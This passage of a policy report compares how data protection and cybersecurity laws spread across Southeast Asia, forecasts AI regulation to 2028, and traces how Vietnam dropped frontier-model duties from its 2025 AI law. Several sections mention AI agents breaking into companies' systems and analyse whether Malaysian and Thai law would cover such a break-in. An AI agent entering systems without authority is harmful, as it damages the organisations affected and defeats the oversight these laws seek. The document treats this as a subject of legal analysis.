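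|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Copied | Copied, with only 72 hours to answer most requests | Mostly copied | Altered: a new right to move data, but no general right to deletion |
| Lawful grounds | Copied | Copied | Altered: consent, with listed exceptions | Altered: consent, with listed exceptions |
| Breach notices | Copied | Copied | Copied, with notice to the Ministry of Public Security | Copied in 2024 |
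| Independent regulator | Altered: a committee that includes senior officials | Missing: the decree to create it is unsigned | Missing: the Ministry of Public Security supervises | Missing: a government department supervises |
| Fines tied to turnover | Missing: at most 5 million baht per contravention | Altered: up to 2 percent of annual revenue | Altered: up to 5 percent of revenue, for transfer violations | Missing: a fixed maximum |
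| Limits on transfers | Copied | Copied, but dependent on the missing regulator | Altered: a dossier for the ministry | Altered: the exporter judges the destination |

The requirement to report data breaches spread most completely. All four countries now use the EU's 72-hour deadline, a number arbitrary enough that they are unlikely to have each come up with it separately. The requirement for an independent regulator spread least, and none of the four has a regulator as separate from government as the GDPR requires.

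Vietnam changed the rules on transferring data abroad the most. According to Paulger's *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (2026), a Vietnamese retailer that moves customer records to a server in Singapore must assess the transfer and send a dossier on it to the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting. The retailer must then review the dossier every six months and keep it ready for a yearly inspection. Some transfers are exempt, such as those of employee data stored in the cloud. While the EU's rules depend on how well the destination protects people, Vietnam's procedure also gives the ministry, which is in charge of the police, a record of who sends what abroad.

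Malaysia's original Act let the government list approved destinations, much as the Commission does, but the government listed none in 14 years, so the provision had no effect. The amendments of 2024 dropped the list and let exporters judge whether a country's law is similar enough to Malaysia's or gives equivalent protection. Each assessment is valid for three years.

Indonesia stayed closer to the EU text. Its implementing regulation of 16 July 2026, known as GR 33, keeps six lawful grounds and three routes for transferring data abroad. All three routes involve a data protection authority that doesn't yet exist. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* (2026), the authority would list adequate countries, issue the standard clauses and approve the internal rules that corporate groups use, and even an exporter that relies on consent must inform it.

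GR 33 also applies to AI, because its explanatory notes name AI as a new technology that triggers a data protection impact assessment. An Indonesian bank that adopts an AI credit model must therefore describe the risks to its customers and how it will reduce them, even though the president hasn't signed either of the planned AI regulations.

Each of the three views fits at least one country. Cambodia's draft law of June 2025 largely mirrors the GDPR's structure, while Brunei's law of March 2025 closely follows Singapore's, according to Paulger. Vietnam and Malaysia look more like mixtures. *From fragmentation to interoperability*, a comparison of Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, describes the result as "selective transplantation" of the GDPR's core principles, combined with local priorities such as security in Vietnam.

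Singapore prefers voluntary guidance for AI but regulates data by statute, so Brunei's choice isn't evidence that Singapore's voluntary approach spreads. Singapore passed its Personal Data Protection Act in 2012. Once companies were used to the rules, it raised the maximum fine for large companies to 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore, effective October 2022.

The older laws also moved closer to European law when legislators amended them. Since 2013, Singapore and Malaysia have both added compulsory breach notices, and Singapore has tied its fines to turnover. An AI law that looks quite unlike the EU's today could also move closer to it later, though this may be slow, since Malaysia took 14 years to make the first major amendments to its data protection law.

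### From the statute to the first fine

Singapore set up its data protection regulator in January 2013, a year and a half before the main duties applied in July 2014. The regulator issued its first fines in April 2016. The largest was S$50,000, for a karaoke chain that had let the details of about 317,000 members leak. The Philippines passed its Data Privacy Act in 2012 but had no working privacy commission until 2016, and the commission adopted a schedule of administrative fines only in 2022.

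Thailand passed its Personal Data Protection Act in 2019 and twice postponed the main provisions, which took full effect in June 2022. The rules for sending data abroad under adequacy decisions and contract clauses took effect only in March 2024. That year the regulator issued its first fine, 7 million baht against an e-commerce company, according to DLA Piper's *Thailand PDPA Crackdown 2025* (2025).

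Enforcement then sped up. On 1 August 2025 the regulator announced eight more fines in five cases, totalling 14.5 million baht, according to GALA's *Thailand's PDPC signals tougher enforcement with multi-million baht fines*. One case involved a government agency and its software developer, after a cyberattack exposed the data of roughly 200,000 people. Each had to pay a little over 150,000 baht, which for the agency was less than one baht per person affected. Still, by fining a state agency, the Thai regulator went further than its counterparts in Malaysia and Singapore can, because the main data protection laws there don't cover government bodies.

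The nine Thai fines totalled about $654,000, according to MLex's *Thai privacy regulator steps up enforcement with fines in five cases* (2025). The sums are low because fines are capped, at 5 million baht per contravention according to One Asia Lawyers. The first fine exceeded that amount, so it must have covered more than one contravention.

The differences in maximum fines matter most for large companies. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion, all of it counted in calculating the fine, could owe up to $40 million under the GDPR. Indonesia could fine it up to $20 million, and Thailand up to about $150,000 for each violation. Malaysia's maximum is 1 million ringgit, or roughly $250,000.

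In Vietnam the maximum fine depends on the offence. The 2023 decree listed types of penalty without amounts, and the law that replaced it in January 2026 added maximum fines, according to EY's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025). An unlawful transfer of data could bring a fine of 5 percent of revenue, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $1 billion. Most other violations carry a maximum of 3 billion dong, or around $115,000. Fines for illegal sales of data are capped separately at ten times the proceeds or 3 billion dong, whichever is higher. EY adds that it is unclear whether revenue from outside Vietnam counts. If it doesn't, a fine of 5 percent might be small for a foreign company with few Vietnamese customers.

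Indonesia still had no data protection authority in early November 2026. Its data protection law dates from 17 October 2022 and gave the government two years to set up the authority, as The Jakarta Post's *Govt moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (2024) reported when the deadline passed. Drafting of the presidential regulation began in late 2022, but the president gave formal permission to proceed only in March 2025. Ministries then negotiated until September, and the law ministry's review started in October. The draft reached the president on 20 May 2026, according to an account of court testimony in PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (2026).

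In July the deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, expected the regulation to be ready in about two months. Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports that it was still with the president on 4 November. Five citizens had already taken the matter to the Constitutional Court, which held a preliminary hearing on 25 June, according to Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026).

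A directorate general of Indonesia's digital ministry supervises data protection in the interim, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The new authority would start with that unit's staff, according to the Indonesian law firm AHP (2026). It would have its own structure but report to the president through the ministry. PPC Land noted in July that the ministry had not described the authority's budget or the process for appointing its leaders.

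Companies risk sanctions under Indonesia's GR 33 from 16 January 2027. *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (Juwita, 2026) reported in September that enforcement was waiting for presidential approval of the authority. If the president hasn't signed by January, Indonesia will have a detailed penalty system before it has the authority meant to run it.

Singapore handled the sequence better, opening the office before the duties took effect. Vietnam avoided the gap by assigning enforcement to a ministry that already had inspectors. Indonesia tried to create a new, partly independent body, and the dispute over where to put it has delayed it for years. At least for governments that begin with neither the staff nor the institution, there is a trade-off between a regulator's independence and how soon it can start work.

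Governments can suspend even provisions already in force, as Myanmar's military authorities did with key parts of the country's privacy law in 2021. Lawyers generally understand that those parts came back into force with the new government in April 2026, according to Drew Network Asia.

### ASEAN's framework and model clauses

ASEAN agreed on a voluntary framework for personal data protection in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR. The framework's principles cover consent, accuracy, security, access and correction, transfers, retention and accountability. Most of these reappear in national laws. The framework has no fines or regional regulator.

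The model contractual clauses of 2021 have been more useful. They are ready-made terms that two companies can put in a contract when one sends personal data to the other. The recipient's promises include protecting the data and using it only for agreed purposes. A small exporter can use these clauses without paying a lawyer to write its own.

Thailand's transfer rules recognise both the ASEAN and EU contract clauses as valid safeguards, so Thailand didn't have to choose one model. Malaysia's guideline of April 2025 also refers to both. A Thai hotel chain that sends guest records to a booking company in Manila can use the ASEAN clauses to meet a binding duty under Thai law. Thailand's rules thus give a voluntary regional text legal force without a treaty.

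The ASEAN clauses satisfy the law in Thailand but have much less effect in Vietnam. A company there may sign them, but it must still prepare a dossier for the Ministry of Public Security, the only mechanism the law recognises. In Indonesia, the status of the clauses is uncertain, and exporters must wait for the future authority to issue its own standard clauses.

When Paulger wrote in July 2026, ASEAN's members were also negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement with provisions on data transfers. The agreement could settle some of these differences, depending on how freely each member can still restrict transfers for security reasons.

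### Why governments adopted these laws

Access to the EU market, the usual explanation, can explain why drafters in Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam read the GDPR closely, but it explains less well why they departed from the parts that matter most to the European Commission. A country whose law the Commission finds adequate can receive European data without special contracts, which helps call centres, software firms and hotels. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a think tank critical of EU regulation, cites a study that found privacy standards outside Europe becoming more European as governments "scrambled to ensure continued market access and political favour". But all three countries passed their laws without any promise of an adequacy decision, and Vietnam's choice of regulator would make one hard to obtain.

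*The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (Corning, 2024) argues that focusing on the laws' similar wording exaggerates the EU's role. As more of daily life moved online, data theft became a domestic problem, and governments looked abroad to learn how to deal with it. Gomes's master's thesis on the GDPR in ASEAN also finds learning important, along with competition, and gives less weight to imitation.

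Domestic breaches probably explain why Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam acted on data protection, and the GDPR explains much of the wording they chose. Malaysia announced in 2018 that it would update its law and considered the GDPR as a model in the hope of curbing data breaches, according to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. In Indonesia, hackers stole millions of records and sold them online. Vietnamese lawmakers wanted to make the illegal trade in personal data unprofitable, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam imposes steep fines on illegal trade of personal data*.

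State control was another motive, most clearly in Vietnam. Paulger describes a separate Vietnamese data law with strict requirements for "core" and "important" data. A government that wants to know what data leaves the country has good reason to adopt transfer rules, regardless of its views on privacy.

These motives apply unevenly to AI. The trade motive is much weaker, because the EU AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision for a country's AI law. A Vietnamese exporter has to meet the EU's rules whether or not Vietnam passes a similar law, so the law wouldn't make access any easier. The closest equivalent is a provision that lets foreign certification bodies check products for the EU market if their country has an agreement with the EU. That could interest a country with a medical device industry, but it gives no reason to copy the rules on frontier models.

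Trade pressure can also come from the United States. Its agreement with Indonesia of 19 February 2026 contains commitments on sending personal data to the US, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. The US government may now have more influence than the EU over this part of Indonesian data policy, and it wants data to move more freely.

Domestic harm is a strong motive for some AI rules. Voters can see a deepfake or lose money to a cloned voice, so labelling requirements and bans on deception have some voters' support. Few people in the region have knowingly suffered from a frontier model's dangerous abilities. The break-ins by AI agents that the EU is looking into might change this, particularly if a similar agent broke into the systems of a bank in Jakarta or Manila.

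State control seems as strong a motive for regulating AI as for regulating data, but it leads governments toward different provisions. Vietnam's ban on fake content that threatens social order and Thailand's proposal for AI processing inside the country both fit this motive, but neither requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. A security ministry might one day want such tests for its own reasons, which could still help frontier safety, though it would probably publish little about the results.

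### Predictions for AI rules

Data protection is an imperfect guide to how AI safety rules will fare. Every shop with a customer list falls under a data law, so regulators can gain experience with local offenders and hear complaints from local victims. Rules for frontier models would apply to only a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign. Regulators would have fewer files to review, but the companies would be harder to take on. The forecasts below run to the end of 2028, and the percentages are rough judgements.

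1. If Thailand and Malaysia pass AI laws, both will keep some form of risk tiers (95 percent). Categories and procedures travel easily, as the 72-hour notice did.
2. No country in the region will have an AI regulator that is independent of its ministries and can impose fines (90 percent). None of the four countries in the table copied the GDPR's version of independence in full.
3. If Malaysia creates a new AI authority, the authority will not fine anyone within two years of the law's passage (85 percent). Singapore needed more than three years for its first data protection fines, and Thailand needed five.
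4. Vietnam will be the first country in the region to penalise a company under a dedicated AI law (80 percent), because existing ministries do the supervising. The first company it penalises will more likely be a local provider or deployer than a foreign model developer (85 percent).
5. At least one government will formally accept ASEAN's or Singapore's voluntary AI material as evidence that a company has met a binding duty (65 percent). The model clauses have already gained this status in Thailand.
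6. Duties to test, secure and report on the most capable models will be rarer in the region's laws than risk tiers (90 percent). Neither trade with the EU nor domestic experience gives governments much reason to adopt them, and those that want control can get it through other provisions. The laws and drafts that already exist offer a first check on this forecast.

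## What happened when cybersecurity law spread through the region

Governments worried that a cyberattack could shut down their country's power, banks or hospitals, which gave them a national security reason to pass cybersecurity laws regardless of what the EU did. Drafters also had several models to choose from. Azmi (2024), in *The Salient Features of the Cyber Security Act 2024*, dates the American law to 2015, China's to 2016, Singapore's and Vietnam's to 2018, and the EU's to 2019.

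Malaysia had national cybersecurity policies from 2006, but none had legal force until parliament passed an Act in 2024. Azmi, a Malaysian law professor, recalls that people expected the Act to deal with online crime, the problem they faced themselves. The Act instead protects the computer systems of government offices and large organisations. Malaysia therefore legislated on a risk that few voters were asking about, which makes cybersecurity a more hopeful precedent for rules on frontier AI than data protection, where laws passed largely because of public anger over leaks.

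### Three laws on critical systems

Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia each have a law in force that regulates critical information infrastructure, the computers that essential services depend on. The table shows each country's rules as they first took effect.

| Point | Singapore (2018) | Thailand (2019) | Malaysia (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | A commissioner designates computer systems | A committee under the prime minister designates organisations | A lead body in each of 11 sectors designates organisations |
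| First incident report | Within 2 hours | Within 24 hours | Immediately, with details within 6 hours |
| Audit | Every two years | Every year | Every two years |
| Licences for security firms | Yes | No | Yes |

Under Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018*, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a system if an essential service needs it and losing it would have "a debilitating effect" on that service. The owner gets at least 14 days to object, and the designation lasts five years. Thailand's *Cyber Security Maintenance Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)* and Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* designate organisations instead, which is quicker but less precise about which systems are critical.

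Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have set different deadlines for a power company to report a break-in to its control system. Singapore's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) Regulations 2018* (2018) required the company to telephone the Commissioner within two hours of discovering it. Malaysia's *Cyber Security (Notification of Cyber Security Incident) Regulations 2024* (2024) require an electronic notice immediately and the main details within six hours. Thailand allows 24 hours, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Details CII Organizations' Cybersecurity Duties* (2024).

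The penalties for failing to report differ much more than the deadlines. Malaysia's maximum is a fine of 500,000 ringgit (about $125,000), ten years in prison, or both. Singapore's 2018 Act set maximums of S$100,000 and two years in prison. Thailand's maximum is a fine of 200,000 baht (about $5,500), a negligible sum for a large bank.

Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all require a yearly risk assessment, with the results submitted within 30 days. In Singapore and Malaysia, the government must approve the auditor. The Thai Act requires both an internal auditor and an independent outside one, but according to Tilleke & Gibbins, the detailed rules of 2024 accept either. If that reading is right, the 2024 rules weakened the requirement for an outside audit, although it remains in the Act.

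Singapore and Malaysia also license firms that sell penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems, or round-the-clock security monitoring. Thailand's Act has no such scheme. Licensing is the least widely shared of the four elements, and Singapore began it only in 2022.

### Evidence of direct borrowing

Malaysia copied a good deal of its Cybersecurity Act from Singapore's. Both define cybersecurity in the same three parts, in the same order and in nearly the same words. Azmi confirms that Malaysia also adopted Singapore's definition of a computer system and its rule that the law covers a system even if only part of it is in the country.

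The reporting rules contain a smaller but more telling match. Both sets of regulations require supplementary information "to the fullest extent practicable" within 14 days, and a match that specific is unlikely to be a coincidence.

From 31 October 2025, Singapore's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) cut the 14-day deadline to 72 hours and added a final report due up to 30 days later. They also cover some incidents on suppliers' connected systems. Malaysia's version of the rule was then only 14 months old. Thailand's first AI drafts likewise followed an EU text that later changed.

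Malaysia's departures from Singapore's approach were deliberate. Azmi explains that sector leads already made designations under an earlier government directive, and that they knew the organisations in their sectors and had good relationships with them. Banks and telecoms companies were also used to rules that applied to whole organisations. Reasons like these are the kind of evidence needed to show selective adaptation. Malaysia's proposed AI law would also have sector leads, so the drafters may be reusing an arrangement that officials know.

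The link between Singapore and Thailand is harder to establish. In a serious incident, both governments can order the owner of a computer to monitor it for a set period, check it for weaknesses, deal with malicious software and preserve its state for investigators. Singapore enacted its list a year before Thailand, but these are also the ordinary steps of responding to a cyberattack. Comparing the wording doesn't settle the matter, because the English text of the Thai Act is an unofficial translation.

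### Vietnam's law and the dispute over China

Vietnam's 2018 law also protected systems that matter to national security, but it went much further than the other three. It banned several kinds of anti-state content and required online services to remove it within 24 hours of an official request. It also required companies to store certain data about Vietnamese users inside the country (data localisation) and required foreign companies to open a local office.

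A decree of August 2022 narrowed the localisation rule, which had appeared to apply to all companies. Domestic companies had to store the data in Vietnam in every case. A foreign company had to do so only if the Minister of Public Security ordered it. The minister could give that order if the company provided one of ten listed services, someone had used the service to break the cybersecurity law, and the company had failed to cooperate with the ministry. The company then had 12 months to store the data locally and open an office in Vietnam.

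Vietnam's National Assembly replaced the 2018 law in December 2025. The Ministry of Public Security's *National Assembly passes Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that 434 of the 443 deputies present voted for the new law, and describes it as a merger of the 2018 law with an older one on information security. The new law took effect on 1 July 2026. According to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025), companies must still give the ministry user information on request, and foreign providers must still open local offices.

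Vietnam's new cybersecurity law gives the Ministry of Public Security "new and expansive responsibilities", according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam approves new cybersecurity law with strict digital ID verification*, although the minister told deputies that the bill did not aim to alter the functions of ministries. The responsibilities include identifying IP addresses and checking who registers online accounts. The law also bans propaganda that defames the government. It applies outside Vietnam as well, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*.

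Critics have long said that Vietnam took its approach from China. China's law came first, and it too combines the protection of critical systems with data localisation, content bans and a large role for the public security ministry. In 2018 Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, noted that Vietnamese officials had attended a Chinese training course the year before, and judged that Vietnam's law closely mimicked China's.

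There are good reasons to doubt that China was the main cause. In 2013, three years before China passed its law, Vietnam was already restricting anti-state content and requiring some online services to keep a server in the country. China's localisation clause applied to operators of critical infrastructure, while Vietnam's applied to online services in general. Vietnam also never blocked Facebook and Google the way China does. It has little wish to depend on China, with which it disputes parts of the South China Sea. In 2016 hackers put messages in the name of a Chinese group on the screens of Vietnam's main airports.

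Vietnamese drafters very probably read the Chinese law and may well have taken ideas from it. But two one-party states that both want to control online speech could write similar bans independently, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than the critics suppose. A shared clause that served neither government's purposes would be much better evidence, but nobody has pointed to one as striking as the 14-day rule in Malaysia.

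Elsewhere in the region, Chinese influence on these laws is harder to find. Azmi names the EU, Australia and Singapore as Malaysia's benchmarks, and neither the Malaysian nor the Thai Act has rules on data localisation or banned content. Thailand and Singapore do restrict online content, but through separate statutes. China may have more influence as a supplier. Bangkok Post's *NCSA & Huawei collaborate to foster cybersecurity in Thailand* reports on cooperation between Thailand's cybersecurity agency and the Chinese equipment maker. A company that trains officials and sells them equipment could shape how they apply a law even if it had no influence on the text.

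### Voluntary norms and shared exercises

In September 2018, ASEAN's ministers agreed in principle to follow 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour that a United Nations expert group had drawn up in 2015. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to do this. Under the norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. They should help a state under attack when it asks, and respect human rights online.

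The norms carry no penalties, and the one on human rights did little to restrain members. Vietnam endorsed it three months after passing a law that banned criticism of the state, and kept such bans when it rewrote the law in 2025.

Cooperation among emergency response teams has gone better. These teams help organisations during cyberattacks and warn others about new ones. Governments benefit from receiving these warnings and give up very little control by sending them. The region's teams have held a joint exercise nearly every year since 2006, and in 2024 ASEAN opened a regional centre in Singapore to help them share information. Domestic law also supports this work, as in Singapore, where the Act makes cooperation with foreign teams one of the Commissioner's functions.

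### Compliance and enforcement

Thailand's Act required the government to complete its detailed rules within a year or explain the delay to the cabinet. The criteria for designating organisations date from 2021, two years after the Act, according to a list of rules published by ThaiCERT, the national emergency response team. The committee published further standards in January 2024, and the two most notable took effect in January 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Lays Out New Cybersecurity Standards* (2024). The 24-hour deadline for incident reports began in June 2024, five years after the Act. Malaysia, by contrast, had its main regulations ready when its Act took effect in August 2024, two months after royal assent.

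There is some evidence that organisations take part in the activities the laws call for. Thailand's cybersecurity agency, NCSA (2026), counted 333 organisations and 1,615 people in its 2025 national exercise and reports a satisfaction rating of 91.2 percent. Attendance was good, but these figures don't show whether the same organisations report real attacks on time.

Penalties are much harder to trace than in data protection, where regulators announce their fines. Singapore does not have to publish its designations, so outsiders may not know which companies have duties under the law. Malaysia's chief executive for cybersecurity can settle certain offences, with the public prosecutor's consent, for up to half the maximum fine. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of critical systems with weak security would help attackers. But it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator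 is enforcing the law privately or not at all.

The clearest case of enforcement in the region concerned speech. In April 2020 Reuters reported, citing sources at Facebook, that Vietnam's state-owned telecoms companies had taken Facebook's local servers offline and slowed its service until it agreed to remove more anti-state posts. Vietnam used its control of the network rather than a fine or a court case. A government with similar control could also press an AI developer to run safety tests, but it would have to want the tests as much as Vietnam wanted the posts removed.

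### State powers and the limits on them

Incident reporting and state powers to intervene seem to transfer well, while independent oversight and limits on the state do not. The first half of this hypothesis is supported, since all three countries require incidents to be reported and give officials strong powers after an attack.

*Cybersecurity Act*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's own account of the law, describes those powers as "calibrated according to the severity" of the incident. For an ordinary threat, officials can question people and demand documents. For a serious one, they can order repairs, enter premises, search computers and, under stricter conditions, take equipment without the owner's consent. In an emergency, the minister can order any person or organisation to take the necessary measures, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

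Malaysia gives its investigators police powers and access to passwords and decryption codes. They normally need a magistrate's warrant to search premises, but can search without one if waiting would harm the investigation or put evidence at risk.

The evidence on limits is more mixed.

| Check on the state | Singapore (2018) | Thailand | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the system | A commissioner, under the minister's directions | Committees led by the prime minister and the digital minister | A committee led by the prime minister |
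| Appeal against orders | To the minister | Only for non-serious threats | None in the Act; appeals cover licences only |
| Court approval to copy or search data after a serious attack | Not required | Required, except in critical emergencies | A warrant when investigating an offence, with an exception for urgency |
| Penalty for officials who leak information | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Singapore lets the owner of a system designated as critical appeal the designation to the minister, who can consult an expert panel but need not follow its advice. This is a weak check, because the minister also directs the Commissioner who makes the designation. Malaysia borrowed heavily from Singapore's Act but left out this appeal. Under its Act, a company can appeal the loss of its licence to sell security services, but not its designation as critical.

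Thailand is the exception because its officials need a court's approval to search data, test computers or seize equipment, and can keep what they seize for no more than 30 days. Singapore's law doesn't require court approval, so Thailand can't have taken the requirement from there. The Thai Act's preamble cites the constitution's conditions for restricting people's rights, which suggests the requirement originated in Thailand. But when a critical threat becomes an emergency, officials can act first and inform the court afterwards.

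The second half of the hypothesis therefore needs rewording. Limits on the state exist in the region, but they seem to come from a country's own constitution and courts rather than from the foreign law it copies. Cybersecurity law is also a poor test of whether independent oversight spreads, because Singapore's Act had no independent oversight for other countries to copy. Data protection law is a fairer test, and none of the four countries examined adopted the GDPR's independent regulator in full.

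Confidentiality rules are one kind of limit that has spread easily. Officials in all three countries risk prison if they disclose what companies tell them, and in Thailand even a negligent leak is a crime. Companies want this protection, and governments give up little by granting it. AI developers would certainly ask for the same before handing over test results or details of a model's weaknesses.

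### An AI agent under existing cybersecurity law

These laws already cover some AI incidents. If an AI agent broke into a Malaysian bank's critical systems, as agents have done to companies elsewhere, the bank would have to notify the authorities immediately. This duty would apply whether a person or a program chose the target, because Malaysia's definition of an incident covers any act "carried out on or through a computer" without lawful authority.

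Thailand's reporting duty is less certain to apply. It covers a "cyber threat", which the Act defines by an *intent* to harm a computer system. An agent that entered a hospital's network while pursuing another task might not have that intent, and its developer might not either.

In both countries the duty to report falls on the victim. The developer may have logs that show what the agent did, but it has no duty to come forward. Malaysia's Act lets the chief executive demand relevant information from any person, including people abroad when the affected system is at least partly in Malaysia, but getting a company in California to comply would be harder.

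Singapore's law may come closer to covering the developers' own infrastructure. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that amendments will later place similar duties on data facility services. If those facilities host advanced models, the duties could help protect the models from theft, but they would not require anyone to test what a model can do.

### Predictions for AI rules

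Like the forecasts from data protection, these are rough and run to the end of 2028.

1. If Malaysia passes an AI law, it will set a deadline of 72 hours or less for a first report of at least some serious AI incidents (75 percent). Officials there already work with a six-hour deadline for cyberattacks.
2. If Thailand and Malaysia pass AI laws, both will let an authority order a company to correct or suspend an AI system (90 percent).
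3. No AI law in the region will create a specialist appeals body that is independent of ministers and can overrule the AI regulator (85 percent). Ordinary courts may still hear some cases, most likely in Thailand.
4. At least one government will publicly use its cybersecurity law to respond to a break-in by an AI agent (60 percent). The powers exist and the agencies have staff, though a government may prefer to handle such a case quietly.
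5. No country in the region will require a licence to sell AI testing services (80 percent). Singapore took four years to start licensing security firms, and the market for AI testers is much younger.
6. If any government in the region makes developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, it will justify the duty mainly by national security or cyberattacks (75 percent). Such a duty remains unlikely, but this is the argument that has already persuaded governments to regulate risks most voters never see.

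## Which frontier safety provisions reached the legal texts

For about nine weeks in autumn 2025, Vietnam looked set to regulate the most capable AI models much as the EU does. The Ministry of Science and Technology had put a version of the EU's rules on general-purpose models into its draft AI law, but the National Assembly passed the law without them. Thailand's draft and Malaysia's proposal contain no equivalent, so Vietnam's drafts are the best evidence of how a government comes to drop such rules.

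### The draft of 6 October 2025

The government asked the ministry for an AI law in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft about a month later. Baker McKenzie (2025) observed that the draft's rules on general-purpose models drew heavily on EU concepts. The 6 October version, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025), supports this observation.

Article 3 of the Vietnamese text defined a general-purpose model as one trained on a large volume of data that can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the base for other products. It defined systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, which could spread on a large scale through the companies that build on them. The EU's definition of systemic risk has nearly the same parts, but the Vietnamese drafters replaced its reference to the Union market with the economy and society, and added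 cross-border effects.

Article 21 gave providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties, listed in the same order as in Article 55 of the EU Act. They had to evaluate the model with standardised tools and adversarial testing, keep assessing and reducing its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers of all general-purpose models needed a policy on intellectual property. They also had to prepare technical documentation and give guidance to companies that built on the model, unless the model was open-source and posed no systemic risk. Of the EU's four basic duties, only the summary of training content was missing.

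The drafters also anticipated where a copied rule might not work. They left out the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and required the government to set its own within six months of the law taking effect and keep it up to date. A model could also qualify because of its actual impact in Vietnam, such as its number of users, or because a new National AI Committee under the prime minister designated it. A provider whose model passed the threshold had to notify the authorities before release, but could argue that the model posed no systemic risk. Article 23 encouraged a voluntary code of practice that would count as evidence of compliance once the authorities approved it.

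Developers abroad could not easily have escaped these duties, because Article 2 covered foreign organisations, wherever they worked, if their AI affected the Vietnamese market or users in Vietnam.

### Stricter rules four days later

The next version, dated 10 October and also titled *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), was stricter in most respects. It would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to assess the model's risks and publish basic information about its abilities, its known dangers and the controls on it. Open-source models would have been exempt unless they posed systemic risk.

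The authorities also gained the power to order a provider to reduce a risk by a deadline or suspend a model while they reassessed it. If a model with systemic risk broke the rules or caused serious harm, they could withdraw it from the Vietnamese market or ban it.

A smaller change narrowed the exemption for testing inside a company. The first draft exempted internal research and testing that wasn't meant to put a product on the market. The second exempted internal testing only if it had no effect on users, third parties or the outside environment. A test that ended in a break-in, like those the EU is now looking into, would have lost this exemption, although a separate one for scientific research might still have applied.

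The table follows the seven frontier safety provisions from the October drafts into the law.

| Provision | Draft of 6 October | Draft of 10 October | Law of 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category for the most capable models | By computation, impact in Vietnam or designation | By impact, technical threshold or designation | None |
| 2. Notification | Before release | Before release | None for models |
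| 3. Capability evaluation | Standardised tools and adversarial testing | Kept | None |
| 4. Risk assessment and mitigation | For models with systemic risk | Kept, with a basic assessment for other general-purpose models that aren't open-source | None for models |
| 5. Serious-incident reporting | For models with systemic risk | Kept | For AI systems, but developers of models must report too |
| 6. Model security | Model and infrastructure | Model, algorithms and data | No specific rule |
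| 7. Powers over developers | General powers over AI systems | Correction, suspension, withdrawal or ban of models | Documents, and suspension or recall of AI systems |

### When the rules disappeared

The compliance obligations for general-purpose models were cut between 10 October and 25 November. On 25 November, Dinh (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, described a new draft that made this cut and also removed requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data in Vietnam. The draft followed a National Assembly discussion on 21 November, according to MLex (2025).

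It is less clear whether the ministry had already removed some of the rules before that discussion. VietNamNet's account of the bill that the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented on 21 November covers four risk levels, fines, liability and labelling, but doesn't mention general-purpose models. However, the library of Vietnam's National Assembly files the first two drafts, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025), among that session's papers under the keyword "systemic risk". This is weak evidence that the term was still in the bill when deputies received it.

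Any obligations that remained in Vietnam's draft AI law in late November were gone from the final text two weeks later. The final text defines neither general-purpose models nor systemic risk. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law.

### The reasons on record

Nobody in the reported debate explained why the rules on models were dropped. The closest thing to a reason came from the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, which was discussing AI systems in general. *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh Gia, 2025) reports that the committee thought the bill's requirements for documents and logs were too detailed. The committee asked the government to cut long lists of requirements so that procedures would not become barriers, and to "shift strongly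 to ex-post supervision", meaning checks after a product is in use.

That advice fits some of the changes to the rules on models. Lawmakers dropped notification and evaluation before release but kept reporting after a serious incident. However, they also dropped the power to suspend or ban a dangerous model, which is a form of supervision after release, and kept conformity assessments for high-risk systems, which take place before use. So a general preference for later checks can't be the whole explanation.

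Ho Duc Thang, who heads the ministry's digital technology institute, said the law was meant to promote innovation, with rules based on risk, and that tightening management was not its main aim (Bảo Bình, 2025, *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued*). The minister called the bill a framework law that could adapt to new technology. Both remarks would support a shorter law, but neither explains why this chapter in particular was cut.

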